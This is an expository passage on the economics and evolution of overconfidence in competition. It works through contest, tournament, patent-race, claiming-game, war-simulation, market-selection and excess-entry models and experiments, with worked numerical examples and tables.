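Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that when all n players share the same bias, each spends 100λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)² in the contest for 100. Spending rises with λ until λ reaches n − 1, then falls. With two players, n − 1 is 1, so any overconfidence reduces effort. The table gives the players' total spending.

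| Players | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 44 | 32 |
| 3 | 67 | 75 | 67 |
| 5 | 80 | 111 | 125 |
| 10 | 90 | 149 | 213 |

Realists' total spending never exceeds the prize, however many of them compete. Five players with λ = 2 spend 22.2 each, or 111 in total, against a prize of 100. Each expects to gain 11.1 but loses 2.2 on average. With five players, total spending exceeds the prize once λ is above about 1.53, which means each player believes they have more than a 27% chance of winning when the true chance is 20%. With twenty players, a λ of about 1.06 is enough.

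This might help to explain why participants in contest experiments typically spend more than theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013) surveyed these experiments and found a median overspend of 72%. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris point out that overrating one's effort can't be the cause in two-player contests, where it reduces spending, but could be in larger ones. Sheremeta lists other explanations, including that people enjoy winning and that they misjudge probabilities. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris suggest, but did not run, an experiment that could separate these explanations by varying both confidence and the number of players.

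A single overconfident player among realists does better than the group in which everyone is overconfident. Solving their equations for five players, some with λ = 2 and the rest realistic, gives these average earnings:

| Overconfident players | Each of them earns | Each realist earns | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.0 | 80 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 83 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 86 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 91 |
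| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 5 | −2.2 | – | 111 |

The first player to become overconfident raises her earnings from 4.0 to 5.3. The second and third also gain by switching, but the fourth player's earnings would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If five owners could each hire either kind of manager, three would choose an overconfident manager and two would choose a realist. In every mixed group, the overconfident players earn more than the realists, so comparing players within a group would make overconfidence look profitable even when an overconfident player would earn more as a realist.

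The size of the error also matters. When some players are realistic and the others share one level of bias, λ, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that the overconfident players work harder only if λ is below (n − 1)², where n is the number of players. With five players, that threshold is 16. Above it, the overconfident players work less and fall behind. In contests with at least two able realists, overconfident players who are less able but think themselves equal put in less effort than those realists and are less likely to win.

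### Who enters and who leaves

Overconfidence also changes how many people compete. Suppose that anyone who stays out can earn 4 elsewhere. Five realists will enter the contest, since each then earns exactly 4. If everyone has λ = 2, nine enter, because each thinks she will still earn 4 against eight rivals. But each spends 16 for an 11% chance of winning and loses 4.9 on average. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that more overconfidence always brings more entrants, even where it also leads to harder competition. In their model, the number of rivals each entrant faces grows in proportion to λ.

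Realists may then drop out. If the others together spend T, a realist's first unit of effort adds 100/T to her expected winnings, so it isn't worth making once T exceeds 100. Five players with λ = 2 are enough to keep every realist out. It takes nine players with λ = 1.2, because they are nearly realistic and don't overspend by much, and twelve with λ = 100, because each is so sure of winning that she hardly tries.

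The five overconfident players who remain lose 2.2 each, so they do worse than the realists, who stayed out and earned nothing.

### Tournaments and promotions

Economists often model promotions as rank-order tournaments, following Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen's 1981 work. Each player's performance is her effort plus some luck, and the best performance wins. In this model, overrating one's effort can make even a two-player competition fiercer.

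For example, suppose the winner gets 100 more than the loser, an effort of e lowers a player's payoff by e²/50, and the difference between the two players' luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. Two realists each choose an effort of about 20 and earn 42 on average. If one of them thinks her effort counts double (λ = 2), she chooses 29 while her rival stays near 20. She then wins 58% of the time but earns only 40.5 on average. She is no longer more likely to win than her rival once λ reaches about 5.7. At λ = 10, she chooses only 14 and wins 45% of the time.

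Her belief has two effects in the tournament. She thinks each unit of effort raises her performance more, which encourages her to work, but she also thinks she is further ahead, which makes the extra performance seem less necessary. In a Tullock contest, only the second effect remains. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris use the fact that such a contest is equivalent to a tournament in which performance is the logarithm of effort, plus a particular kind of luck. Doubling the impact of effort adds the same amount to this logarithm however hard she works, so believing that her effort has twice the impact is equivalent to believing that she has a head start.

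An employer may profit when workers competing in a tournament are overconfident. In 2010 work that Santos-Pinto summarises in the later paper, firms with an overconfident workforce can get the same effort for smaller prizes if confidence makes effort seem more worthwhile. If confidence makes effort seem unnecessary, the firm has to offer stronger incentives. In the example, two workers with λ = 2 would each choose an effort of 32 and earn 29 instead of 42, so the employer gains from their mistake.

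When both players have biased beliefs, the more confident one isn't always more likely to win. In the tournaments that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris analyse, she works harder if she is moderately more confident than a rival who isn't too overconfident. In the simplest two-player Tullock contest, their conditions imply that the players work equally hard only if their λs are equal or multiply to 1, so the player whose λ is closer to 1, measured as a ratio, works harder. For example, a player with λ = 1.5 will usually beat one with λ = 3. An able player can even become likely to lose to a weaker one if she is so confident that she makes little effort.

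Winning one round of a career changes what people believe about themselves. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, study a newcomer who is unsure of his ability and overrates it. A first win increases his bias if he was unlikely to be talented and reduces it otherwise. For example, suppose talented newcomers win the first round 75% of the time and others 50%. If a newcomer has a 10% chance of being talented but thinks it is 20%, a win raises the correct estimate to 14% and his own to 27%, so his error grows from 10 points to 13. If he has a 70% chance but thinks it is 80%, a win raises the correct estimate to 78% and his own to 86%, so his error shrinks to 8 points. In the model, overconfidence can raise the newcomer's effort in both rounds, making him more likely to win the whole contest.

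Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2023), in *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market*, find that in a model of promotions, overconfident workers try harder, win promotion more often and see their wages grow faster. This offers one explanation for why overconfident people often reach the top of organisations. Among those promoted, however, the overconfident workers have lower expected ability than the others, because promotion is weaker evidence of ability when someone won it partly by working unusually hard.

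Overprecision can have a similar effect by changing how much risk people take. Santos-Pinto describes a 2008 model by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor in which managers compete to become chief executive by choosing how much risk to take. Those who underestimate the risk of their projects are more likely to win the job.

### Patent races

A simple research race fits the Tullock rule. Suppose two firms each commit a research budget at the start, and each firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment is proportional to its budget. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the combined budget. If neither firm minds waiting for the discovery, the results above apply directly, including the result that a firm spends less when it overrates its researchers.

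Many firms instead pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins. In a simple model of this, each firm chooses a discovery rate. At a rate of 0.2, a firm working alone would take five years on average to make the discovery. Research at rate x costs 167x² a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the annual cost. The prize is again 100, and firms don't discount the future. A firm with rate x facing a rival with rate y expects to earn (100x − 167x²)/(x + y).

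| Beliefs | Firm 1's rate | Firm 2's rate | Firm 1 wins | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Average years to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2.5 |
| Firm 1 thinks research costs half as much | 0.34 | 0.23 | 60% | 25.9 | 24.8 | 1.8 |
| Firm 1 thinks it makes discoveries twice as fast | 0.27 | 0.21 | 55% | 30.8 | 28.6 | 2.1 |

In the race, both errors make firm 1 speed up. In the one-off contest, a firm that overrated its researchers spent less because it thought it had nearly won. In the race, it also expects the contest to end soon, and so to pay for a fast pace only briefly.

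Firm 2 speeds up too, whereas in the quantity game the rival retreated, which made bias profitable. A faster opponent shortens the race, so firm 2 would pay for any extra speed over a shorter time. Rates are therefore strategic complements. Firm 1 wins more often and stays ahead of its rival, but it earns less than it would have with correct beliefs. It would do slightly better by being too pessimistic. If it overestimated the cost of research by 20%, both firms would slow down and it would earn 33.7. The public, however, gets the discovery sooner when a firm is overconfident.

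Englmaier's overoptimistic managers, by contrast, put in less effort because they think they have a head start, much as two overconfident players do in the Tullock contest. The effect of overconfidence on a firm in a research race therefore depends on whether its leaders overestimate how far they have got or how fast they are going.

The pay-as-you-go model also assumes that past work brings a firm no closer to success, so neither firm ever pulls ahead. If progress accumulates and rivals can see it, one firm becomes the favourite. Dixit's result suggests that this firm would gain the most from a belief that commits it to continuing, provided the laggard would rather give up than pay to catch up.

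## Natural selection and market selection of overconfident competitors

In the capacity and quantity games, a biased competitor gained because her rivals saw her bias and backed off. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfident players can take over the population even though players can't detect each other's bias and so never back off because of it.

### The claiming game

Two players come across a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, she takes it at no cost. If both do, they fight, each pays c, and the stronger one gets the resource. If neither does, it goes to waste. A player's average payoff, which Johnson and Fowler treat as her evolutionary fitness, is

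p_W(r − c) − p_L c + p_O r

where p_W is her chance of winning a fight, p_L her chance of losing one, and p_O her chance of taking the resource unopposed.

A player claims if she thinks she is stronger than her rival, but she can misjudge this in two ways. She overrates or underrates her rival's strength, with equal probability, by an amount ε, called her perception error. She may also overrate her own strength by a fixed amount k, which is zero for an unbiased player and negative for an underconfident one. One unit of strength is the typical gap between two players, measured as a standard deviation.

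Suppose r is 2, c is 1, ε is 0.5 and both players are unbiased. A player who is stronger by 0.3 overrates her rival half the time, concludes that she is weaker, and does not claim the resource. Her rival claims it only when he underrates her, which is also half the time. She therefore wins a fight a quarter of the time, takes the resource unopposed another quarter, and earns 0.75 on average. If she is instead overconfident, with k = 0.5, she always claims and earns 1.5 on average. Two thirds of the gain comes from resources her rival leaves unclaimed, and the rest from additional fights, which she wins because she is stronger.

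If she is weaker by 0.7, the bias hurts her. An unbiased player in that position never claims and earns nothing, while the overconfident player claims half the time, always against a rival who also claims, and loses 0.5 on average.

| Her real position | Share of encounters | She earns if unbiased | She earns with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger by more than 0.5 | 31% | 2 | 2 |
| Stronger by up to 0.5 | 19% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
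| Weaker by up to 0.5 | 19% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weaker by 0.5 to 1 | 15% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Weaker by more than 1 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The overconfident player earns more, so her type spreads, but everyone's earnings fall as it does. When both players have k = 0.5, the share of encounters that end in a fight rises from about 10% to 34%, and each player averages 0.66. An unbiased player in that population would average only 0.59, so nobody gains by becoming unbiased. The owners faced the same prisoner's dilemma when hiring managers, although here no one is trying to influence anyone.

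### When selection favours overconfidence

Whether the bias spreads depends on how large the prize is relative to the cost of fighting. Close calls determine the result. These are encounters in which the gap a player perceives, before adding her own bias, is smaller than ε. A player with k = ε claims the prize in all of them, and a player with k = −ε claims it in none. Across these encounters, a player is as likely to be the weaker one as the stronger one.

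Suppose all her rivals have k = ε. When she is weaker, the rival always claims and she loses c. When she is stronger, he claims half the time, so she averages r − c/2. Claiming in close calls therefore brings her r/2 − 3c/4 on average, which is positive if r/c is above 3/2. If all her rivals have k = −ε instead, they leave much more behind, and claiming brings her 3r/4 − c/4. That is positive as soon as r/c is above 1/3. Johnson and Fowler's equilibria change at these two ratios:

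- **r/c above 3/2.** Everyone is overconfident, by exactly the size of the perception error.
- **r/c between 1/3 and 3/2.** The population can settle into a mix of overconfident players (k = ε) and underconfident ones (k = −ε), with a share (3r − c)/(r + 2c) of overconfident players. If the prize equals the cost, this share is two thirds. An unbiased population is also possible, but only if perception errors are small enough.
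- **r/c below 1/3.** Everyone is underconfident by the size of the error. With moderate errors, a mix of unbiased and very underconfident players (k = −2ε) is possible too.

Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which errors follow a normal distribution, since errors of a constant size are unrealistic. The two thresholds then merge into one, at an r/c of about 0.7. Overconfidence is the only equilibrium above this threshold, and underconfidence is the only one below it. Accurate self-assessment survives only if r/c is exactly at the threshold. The threshold stays at about 0.7 with three players, and it drops to about 0.45 if winners bear only a fifth of the cost that losers bear. In all versions, larger perception errors strengthen the bias in whichever direction selection favours. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect extreme overconfidence where people understand their rivals least,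 and they give new and complex technologies as one example.

The bias in this model concerns strength. Players don't consider c, the harm a fight would do them, when they decide, so underestimating it would not change their behavior.

### Hawks, doves and rivals who learn

Biologists usually analyse such conflicts with the Hawk-Dove game, in which Hawks always fight for a resource and Doves always give way. Hawks take over when the prize exceeds the cost of injury, and the population settles into a mix of the two when the cost is larger. Johnson and Fowler show that this game is a special case of theirs, in which a Hawk has infinite confidence and a Dove has none. When intermediate levels of confidence are possible, moderate overconfidence does better than either extreme. With the numbers above, Hawks average zero when everyone is a Hawk. A newcomer with k = 0.5 would average 0.33, because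 she stays out of the fights she is sure to lose. Overconfidence can also take over in their model when the cost of a fight exceeds the prize, as the threshold of 0.7 implies.

Rivals may respond to a bias even if they never detect it. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) simulates small groups whose members play Hawk-Dove many times, don't recognise one another, and learn from experience which action earns more. In a group of ten, where the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 4, learning leads about five members to play Hawk and five to play Dove. Under the paper's payoff rules, the Hawks then earn 0.67 per contest and the Doves 0.44, but no Dove would gain by switching, because a sixth Hawk would earn only 0.33.

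A group member who overvalues the prize keeps playing Hawk even when it isn't worthwhile. This makes Hawk less rewarding for the others, who learn to play Dove and leave her the better role. When McNamara and colleagues let this bias evolve, it rose quickly to a stable level. They point out that it can equally be described as playing down the cost of losing, which makes it closer to risk optimism than anything in Johnson and Fowler's model. But the advantage depends on the group being small. In a group of 100, half of them Hawks, a Hawk earns only 0.02 more than a Dove, so pushing others into the worse role brings little benefit.

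### Would a correct belief do as well?

The main objection to Johnson and Fowler's model is that its players need a false belief only because they follow a poor rule for deciding when to fight. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) note in *Evolution*, a commentary published alongside the model, that the winning behaviour could arise in two ways. Players might fight only when they think they are stronger, and overestimate their strength. Or they might judge their own strength correctly but fight even opponents who seem slightly stronger, because they know they could be wrong about the opponent.

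In the worked example, an unbiased player who claimed unless her rival looked more than 0.5 stronger would make the same choices as the player with k = 0.5, and would also average 0.88. If the rule made players claim even more readily, underconfident players would do best. The model therefore shows that selection favours a certain willingness to claim, and whether this requires overconfidence depends on the assumed decision rule.

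*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes cognitive biases, which are errors in what someone believes, from outcome biases, which are errors in what she does. Outcome biases are suboptimal, but a cognitive bias can be part of optimal behaviour. Selection acts on behaviour, so an explanation of overconfidence must also show why the behaviour would come from a false belief rather than from a correct belief and a better decision rule. Marshall and colleagues think that accounts based on success in conflict, or on deceiving others, do not yet adequately explain this.

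Johnson and Fowler had anticipated part of this. In their supplement, they show that overconfident players act as if they had calculated the odds and accepted a certain amount of risk, and they argue that the bias is a less demanding way to produce the same behaviour. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) extends this argument. A bias may need less brainpower than a calculation, work faster, or evolve more easily from existing traits. It may also be the best design evolution can reach, if a better one would require many generations of doing worse. Gannon and Zhang cite a comparison by Jeffrey Ely, who likens evolution to Microsoft Office updates that patch a program without redesigning it. They also cite work by Zhang which finds that evolution favours optimistic beliefs in someone who is too averse to risk.

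This reply makes the case for overconfidence depend on facts about brains that aren't in the model. McKay and Efferson argued in 2010 that a biased belief can be adaptive only if something limits people's capacity to form correct beliefs. Such limits are plausible for individuals, who are poor at calculating with probabilities, but less plausible for a company's board, which can hire analysts and take months over a decision.

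The two designs also respond differently when the cost of fighting changes. If it rose from 1 to 8, the player with k = 0.5 would go on claiming as before, while a player who understood the odds would stop. Against unbiased rivals, the first player's bias would then lower her earnings by about 0.8 per encounter. Johnson and Fowler accept that a bias that evolved when the costs of fighting were low may do harm now that some fights have very high costs.

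*The evolution of error* places overconfidence within error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, it is better to err towards the less harmful one. The standard example is the smoke alarm, which manufacturers make oversensitive because a false alarm is much less serious than a missed fire. But the same reasoning favours pessimism about deadly dangers. Johnson and colleagues describe a model in which animals that overestimate the risk from predators die less often than animals that judge it correctly, because missing a meal is less harmful than being eaten. The theory therefore gives no general support for underestimating danger. Anneli Jefferson argues that it also fits the data on human optimism poorly, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

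### When players can bluff as well

The claiming game leaves out bluffing, because its players cannot signal confidence. Biologists often consider bluffs unstable, because selection favours rivals who see through them. Johnson and Fowler reply that calling a bluff is dangerous when the other side may be armed. They add, following Robert Trivers, that a bluff may be harder to detect when the bluffer believes it.

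*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models how the two traits evolve together. Each player has a real ability, a higher ability she believes she has (overconfidence), and a higher ability she displays to others (bluffing). She claims the resource if her believed ability exceeds the ability her rival displays. Players are connected in a network and copy neighbours who do better.

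Suppose a player has an ability of 0.5 and her rival has 0.6. If she displays 0.8, he gives way, but she gains nothing unless she claims the resource. She won't claim it if she believes her ability is 0.5 and sees his as 0.6. If she believes hers is 0.7, she claims the resource and gets it without a fight. If he bluffs too, she needs even more confidence before she will claim. When everyone exaggerates their ability by 0.3 and also overrates it by 0.3, the two errors cancel and all players can tell who is stronger. In such a population, a player who judged her own ability accurately would keep backing down from weaker rivals.

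This fits what Li and colleagues observed. When nothing punished deception, players who bluffed little died out first. Among the remaining heavy bluffers, the more overconfident did better, until the whole population had high levels of both traits. When conflicts could expose bluffers, those exposed dropped to the lowest levels of overconfidence and bluffing present, and both traits declined across the population. Overconfidence nearly disappeared when conflict was frequent and punishment certain, while bluffing always settled at a higher level than overconfidence. The size of the prize relative to the cost of conflict, which determines the outcome in Johnson and Fowler's model, had little effect on overconfidence in this one. More capable players evolved to be more overconfident and to bluff more, since they seldom lost when challenged.

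### Winning a war of conquest

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulates 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state collects resources from its provinces and attacks the neighbour it thinks it is most likely to beat, if it puts its chances above 50%. States judge their rivals' strength correctly but multiply their own by a confidence factor. The typical state starts out unbiased. The side with more resources is more likely to win a battle, and the winner takes a province.

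Across 200 simulation runs, the surviving states were mostly overconfident, even though the extra wars that overconfidence led states to start were all against stronger opponents. In most runs, a single state ended up with everything. States with a moderate bias did best, and in one typical run the winning type overestimated its resources about fourfold.

Overconfident states have an advantage in the simulation partly because they often attack the same weak neighbour at once, forcing it to split its defences. Defensive alliances could have reduced this advantage, but the simulation had none. Another reason is what Johnson and colleagues call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, and although many of them perish, a few win several in a row and become too large to stop.

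The lottery effect can reward a strategy that loses on average. Suppose 100 cautious firms each keep 10, while 100 bold firms each start with 10 and bet everything, double or nothing, three times in a row, with a 45% chance of winning each bet. About nine bold firms end up with 80 and the other bold firms with nothing. The bold firms average 7.3, less than the cautious firms' 10, but the nine richest firms are all bold. Van Veelen and Nowak make this point with roulette players and conclude that overconfidence should do well where the winner takes all. Anyone who studies only the survivors of such a competition will find them overconfident, even if the bias lowered each firm's expected winnings.

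The war model's results also depend on how good states think their odds must be before they attack. If states attack only when they think their chances are well above 50%, those that judge their chances accurately pass up wars they would probably win, and overconfidence is an even greater advantage. If states are willing to attack at worse odds, underconfident ones do best. Real states may not gain from overconfidence. According to studies cited in the simulation paper, countries that start wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and more than half since 1945.

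### When markets remove false beliefs

The market selection hypothesis is the investor counterpart to Alchian and Friedman's argument about unprofitable firms. Under this hypothesis, investors with false beliefs lose their money to those with correct ones, until only correct beliefs influence prices.

In a simple example of market selection, two investors bet all their wealth on every toss of a fair coin, dividing it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. They split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the correct outcome. One investor, the realist, knows that the coin is fair, and the other, the optimist, thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8, so one head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96. If they start with equal wealth and half the tosses are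 heads, the optimist holds about 11% of the total after 100 tosses and less than 2% after 200.

Gannon and Zhang summarise research on how general this is. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that investors with correct beliefs come to dominate if everyone has a particular attitude to risk. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that when investors also choose how much to save, the result holds whatever their attitudes to risk. Both results require complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible outcome.

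In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley found that an investor's survival in complete markets depends only on the accuracy of her beliefs and her patience. In the coin example, the optimist's error costs her about 2% of her relative wealth per toss, so she could keep up by saving about 2% more of her wealth each round than the realist does. They also showed that the hypothesis can fail when markets are incomplete. This matters for founders because outsiders can seldom bet against a private company, and without such bets, a founder who overrates the company doesn't lose money to them.

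In an earlier paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) found a different way for false beliefs to survive. They considered investors who underestimate how risky an asset is and whose trades are too small to move prices. These investors hold more of the risky asset, so they can earn higher average returns than equally cautious investors who judge the risk correctly, and can end up with most of the wealth.

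For example, suppose a risky asset gains 30% or loses 20% each year, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. A cautious investor who understands this might keep 40% of her wealth in the asset. Over 100 good years and 100 bad ones, her wealth would grow about 20-fold. An investor with the same tolerance for risk who underestimates the asset's risk might hold 80%, and her wealth would grow about 59-fold. If she held 160%, using borrowed money, her wealth would less than double. The moderate optimist gets richer than the realist because the realist's caution slowed her wealth's growth. But the optimist is bearing more risk than she would accept if she understood it, so she isn't better off by her own standards.

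Even where selection works, it can be slow. If the optimist in the coin example thought heads had a 51% chance, she would lose half her relative wealth only after about 3,500 tosses. Errors about rare disasters can last longer and be profitable in the meantime. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one investor thinks the chance is 1%. In the same kind of betting market, she gains about 1% on a realist in each year without a disaster and loses half her relative wealth when one happens. There is a 55% chance that no disaster happens in thirty years, in which case her wealth relative to the realist's grows by 36%.

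The market selection argument also depends on no investor being large enough to change how others trade. In Kyle and Wang's model, an overconfident fund manager survives because there is only one rival, who trades less when the overconfident manager trades more.

### Entrepreneurs whose mistakes inform others

Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, propose that overconfidence might survive because it helps the group, even though it harms the overconfident person. They start from the premise that sensible people often copy one another and so don't reveal what they know.

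Suppose people decide one after another whether to enter a new line of business. Each has a private hunch about whether it is worth entering, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose. If the first two enter, a rational third person should enter even if her hunch is against it, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so they all enter too, and nobody learns anything more from their choices. If people follow their own hunch when the evidence is evenly balanced, the group settles on the right answer about 84% of the time.

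An overconfident entrepreneur trusts her hunch and ignores the crowd. When she goes against two predecessors, she is right only 30% of the time, so her overconfidence hurts her. But her choice reveals her hunch to others. If the first eleven people all did this, people who came later could follow the majority and be right 92% of the time.

A group with some overconfident members may therefore do better than one of only rational imitators. But within the group, the imitators earn more than the overconfident entrepreneurs they learn from, so overconfidence lasts only if groups with such entrepreneurs grow fast enough to offset that disadvantage.

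## Confidence and entry: keeping rivals out and entering too often

Bernardo and Welch's overconfident entrepreneurs help those who come after them. Most founders would rather not have competitors, and a show of confidence might keep them away. But Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that overconfidence also brings more people into a contest, so a confident founder could just as well face many rivals. Experiments have found both effects.

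### Why a rival would believe it

Suppose an incumbent holds a market worth 10, and a challenger can either compete for it or earn 6 elsewhere. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only their own type. A strong competitor beats a weak one, and equally matched competitors each win half the time. A weak challenger always stays out, because competing would earn him at most 5 on average. A strong challenger wants to compete with a weak incumbent, which would earn him 10, but not with a strong one, which would earn him 5 on average. A weak incumbent would therefore like to appear strong.

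If claiming to be strong costs nothing, every incumbent does it. A strong challenger then learns nothing from the claim and competes, because he expects 7.5. If challengers believe it, a false claim saves a weak incumbent 10 half the time, or 5 on average. She won't make a claim that costs more than that, so challengers can believe anyone who makes one. If the claim costs 3, a quarter of weak incumbents bluff, one claim in five is false, and strong challengers give way 60% of the time.

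To deter challengers, a claim of strength therefore has to be hard to fake, or has to hurt a bluffer who is challenged. This is true even of sincere claims. An incumbent who wrongly thinks she is strong sees no risk in saying so, but her claim is no more informative than a bluff. If more than a quarter of weak incumbents thought they were strong, a strong challenger who knew this would always compete.

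Unlike the belief in the capacity game, the claim works only by changing the challenger's opinion of the incumbent's strength.

### Stating one's confidence before a tournament

*Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven, 2013) tested this kind of deterrence in Amsterdam with 464 people, nearly all undergraduates. Participants formed groups of four and had eight minutes to solve 15 puzzles from a standard reasoning test. They then stated how likely they were to be in the top two of their group. The experimenters paid up to €10 for accurate estimates, under a rule that made it best to answer honestly unless something else was at stake.

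In the deterrence treatment, each sender was already in a tournament against one receiver from the same group, and whoever ranked better won €10. The receiver saw the sender's stated confidence and could leave with €5.50, which gave the sender the €10. Everyone knew this before stating their confidence. They had already taken the test by then, so a claim could change the receiver's decision but not anyone's score.

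Men put their chances at 65% on average when nobody would see the number, and at 73% when they were senders in the deterrence treatment. Women's claims didn't change significantly. In another treatment, receivers saw the number but had to compete regardless. Claims hardly rose there, which suggests the men were not simply showing off.

The claims had a large effect on receivers. Of the 25 who were at least as confident as their sender, 23 entered the tournament, compared with four of the 23 who were less confident. Some of this difference comes from the receivers' own confidence, but Charness and colleagues separated the two influences and found that the sender's claim still had a substantial effect. In sessions where leaving paid only €3.50, 28 of 30 receivers entered, so the claim could have made little difference.

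Senders gained from exaggerating and could have gained more by exaggerating further. Under Charness and colleagues' assumptions about rivals, a sender who believed her chance was 65% but stated 75% would deter about one more receiver in eight. This would earn her about 65 cents and cost her about 10 cents in accuracy payments. They estimate that a sender who believed 60% should have stated 80%. Men exaggerated about half as much as would have been profitable, and women hardly exaggerated at all. Receivers seem to have taken the stated numbers at face value.

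Low confidence also kept able people from entering. Female receivers entered 37.5% of the time, compared with 75% for male receivers, although their test scores were nearly the same. The gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for the women's lower stated confidence.

The experimenters also reversed the incentive in a "hustler" treatment, named after the pool player who hides his skill. A sender earned €15 or €25 if the receiver entered and €10 if not. Male senders now put their chances at 53% and female senders at 51%. *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), the article that came out of this work, reports the same pattern, with men inflating their confidence to deter entry and both sexes deflating it to encourage entry. People seem to adjust their stated confidence to whatever earns them more, which isn't always overconfidence.

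Male receivers in the deterrence treatment claimed 76% even though no sender would see the figure, so calculated bluffing can't explain everything the men did. Charness and colleagues think appearing confident helps so often in everyday rivalry that men do it out of habit when a situation looks similar. They suspect the senders believed their own numbers too, but they measured only what people stated.

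### When confidence starts fights

A receiver in Amsterdam could leave with more than half the prize but could not attack first. In a war game that Dominic Johnson and colleagues published in 2006, players acted as political leaders in a dispute and could attack each other. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) recounts that men, but not women, were overconfident about their chances, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst.

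*Dead Certain* surveyed 130 male students on how they would respond, as US president, to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis, the students chose between some form of concession, negotiation and attack, then rated how likely their choice was to succeed. More confident students chose more aggressive policies. This is weaker evidence than the war game, because the students rated a policy they had already picked, and choosing to attack may have made them feel more certain. The crises were also invented, so there was no way to tell whether the students were too confident.

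These experiments are about how confidence affects the confident person's own choices, whereas the Amsterdam experiment is about how it affects the other side. Both effects can occur at once, as when a leader who expects to win scares off one neighbour and attacks another who would have left her alone.

### Camerer and Lovallo's experiment

Starting a business is a choice of this kind, since a founder acts on her own confidence whether or not it impresses anyone. In a 1988 survey of nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% thought any business like theirs had at least a 70% chance.

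Camerer and Lovallo (1999) studied this in the laboratory in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*. In each round, 12 to 16 people decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. The entrants who ranked within this capacity shared $50, with the largest share going to the best. Every other entrant lost $10. If the capacity was four and nine people entered, four would share $50 and five would lose $50 between them, so the group would break even. Players who cared only about their average earnings, and had no reason to expect to outrank the others, should therefore have stopped entering at eight or nine.

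Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia decided it in others. Nobody learned their rank until the end. Each person played both kinds of round, so a general taste for risk could not explain a difference between the two kinds.

When chance decided the outcome, few enough people entered that entrants as a group made money. More people entered when skill decided it, and profits fell. Participants also forecast how many people would enter, so the entrants hadn't overlooked their competitors. Many expected the average entrant to lose money but expected to make money themselves.

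For half of the sessions, recruiters told volunteers in advance that knowledge of sports or current affairs would affect their earnings, so the people who turned up were those who thought they knew a lot. Facing such rivals should have made each of them more cautious, but the difference between skill rounds and chance rounds was much larger than in the other sessions, and the entrants lost money as a group in most of the skill rounds.

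Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake **reference-group neglect**, forgetting that the other entrants also chose to enter because they think they are good. Suppose only the better half of a population volunteers for a quiz. Someone who knows more than 80% of the population then knows more than just 60% of the volunteers, and for someone who knows more than 60% of the population, the figure drops to 20%. Both could judge their own knowledge correctly and still overestimate their rank in the quiz, because they compared themselves with the whole population instead of the other volunteers.

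Markets can also be overcrowded without anyone making a mistake. Fischbacher and Thöni (2007), in *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, note that markets which reward relative performance tend to attract more entrants than is efficient. Suppose people can either enter a draw for a prize of 100 or earn 10 elsewhere. If ten enter, each can expect to win 10 on average, the same as they would earn elsewhere, but together they collect only 100. If one had entered and nine had worked elsewhere, they would have collected 190. This effect is present whether chance or skill decides the ranking, so Camerer and Lovallo could use the chance rounds to separate it from overconfidence.

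People may also enter simply because they like to bet on themselves. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people seek out uncertain gambles when the uncertainty concerns their own competence, and that overconfidence as such plays no role in entry. Their experiment supports this account, though it also finds reference-group neglect. A taste for such bets would explain why people accept worse odds in a test of skill, but not why they would expect to profit where they expect others to lose money.

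### Too much entry into easy contests, too little into hard ones

People tend to place themselves above others on easy tasks and below others on hard ones, so overconfidence shouldn't overcrowd every market. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, and Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, both found that people entered contests on easy tasks too often, at the expense of contests on hard ones. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma also compared founders with working professionals who had thought about starting a firm but hadn't. Both groups had based their decisions mainly on their view of their own competence and had paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition.

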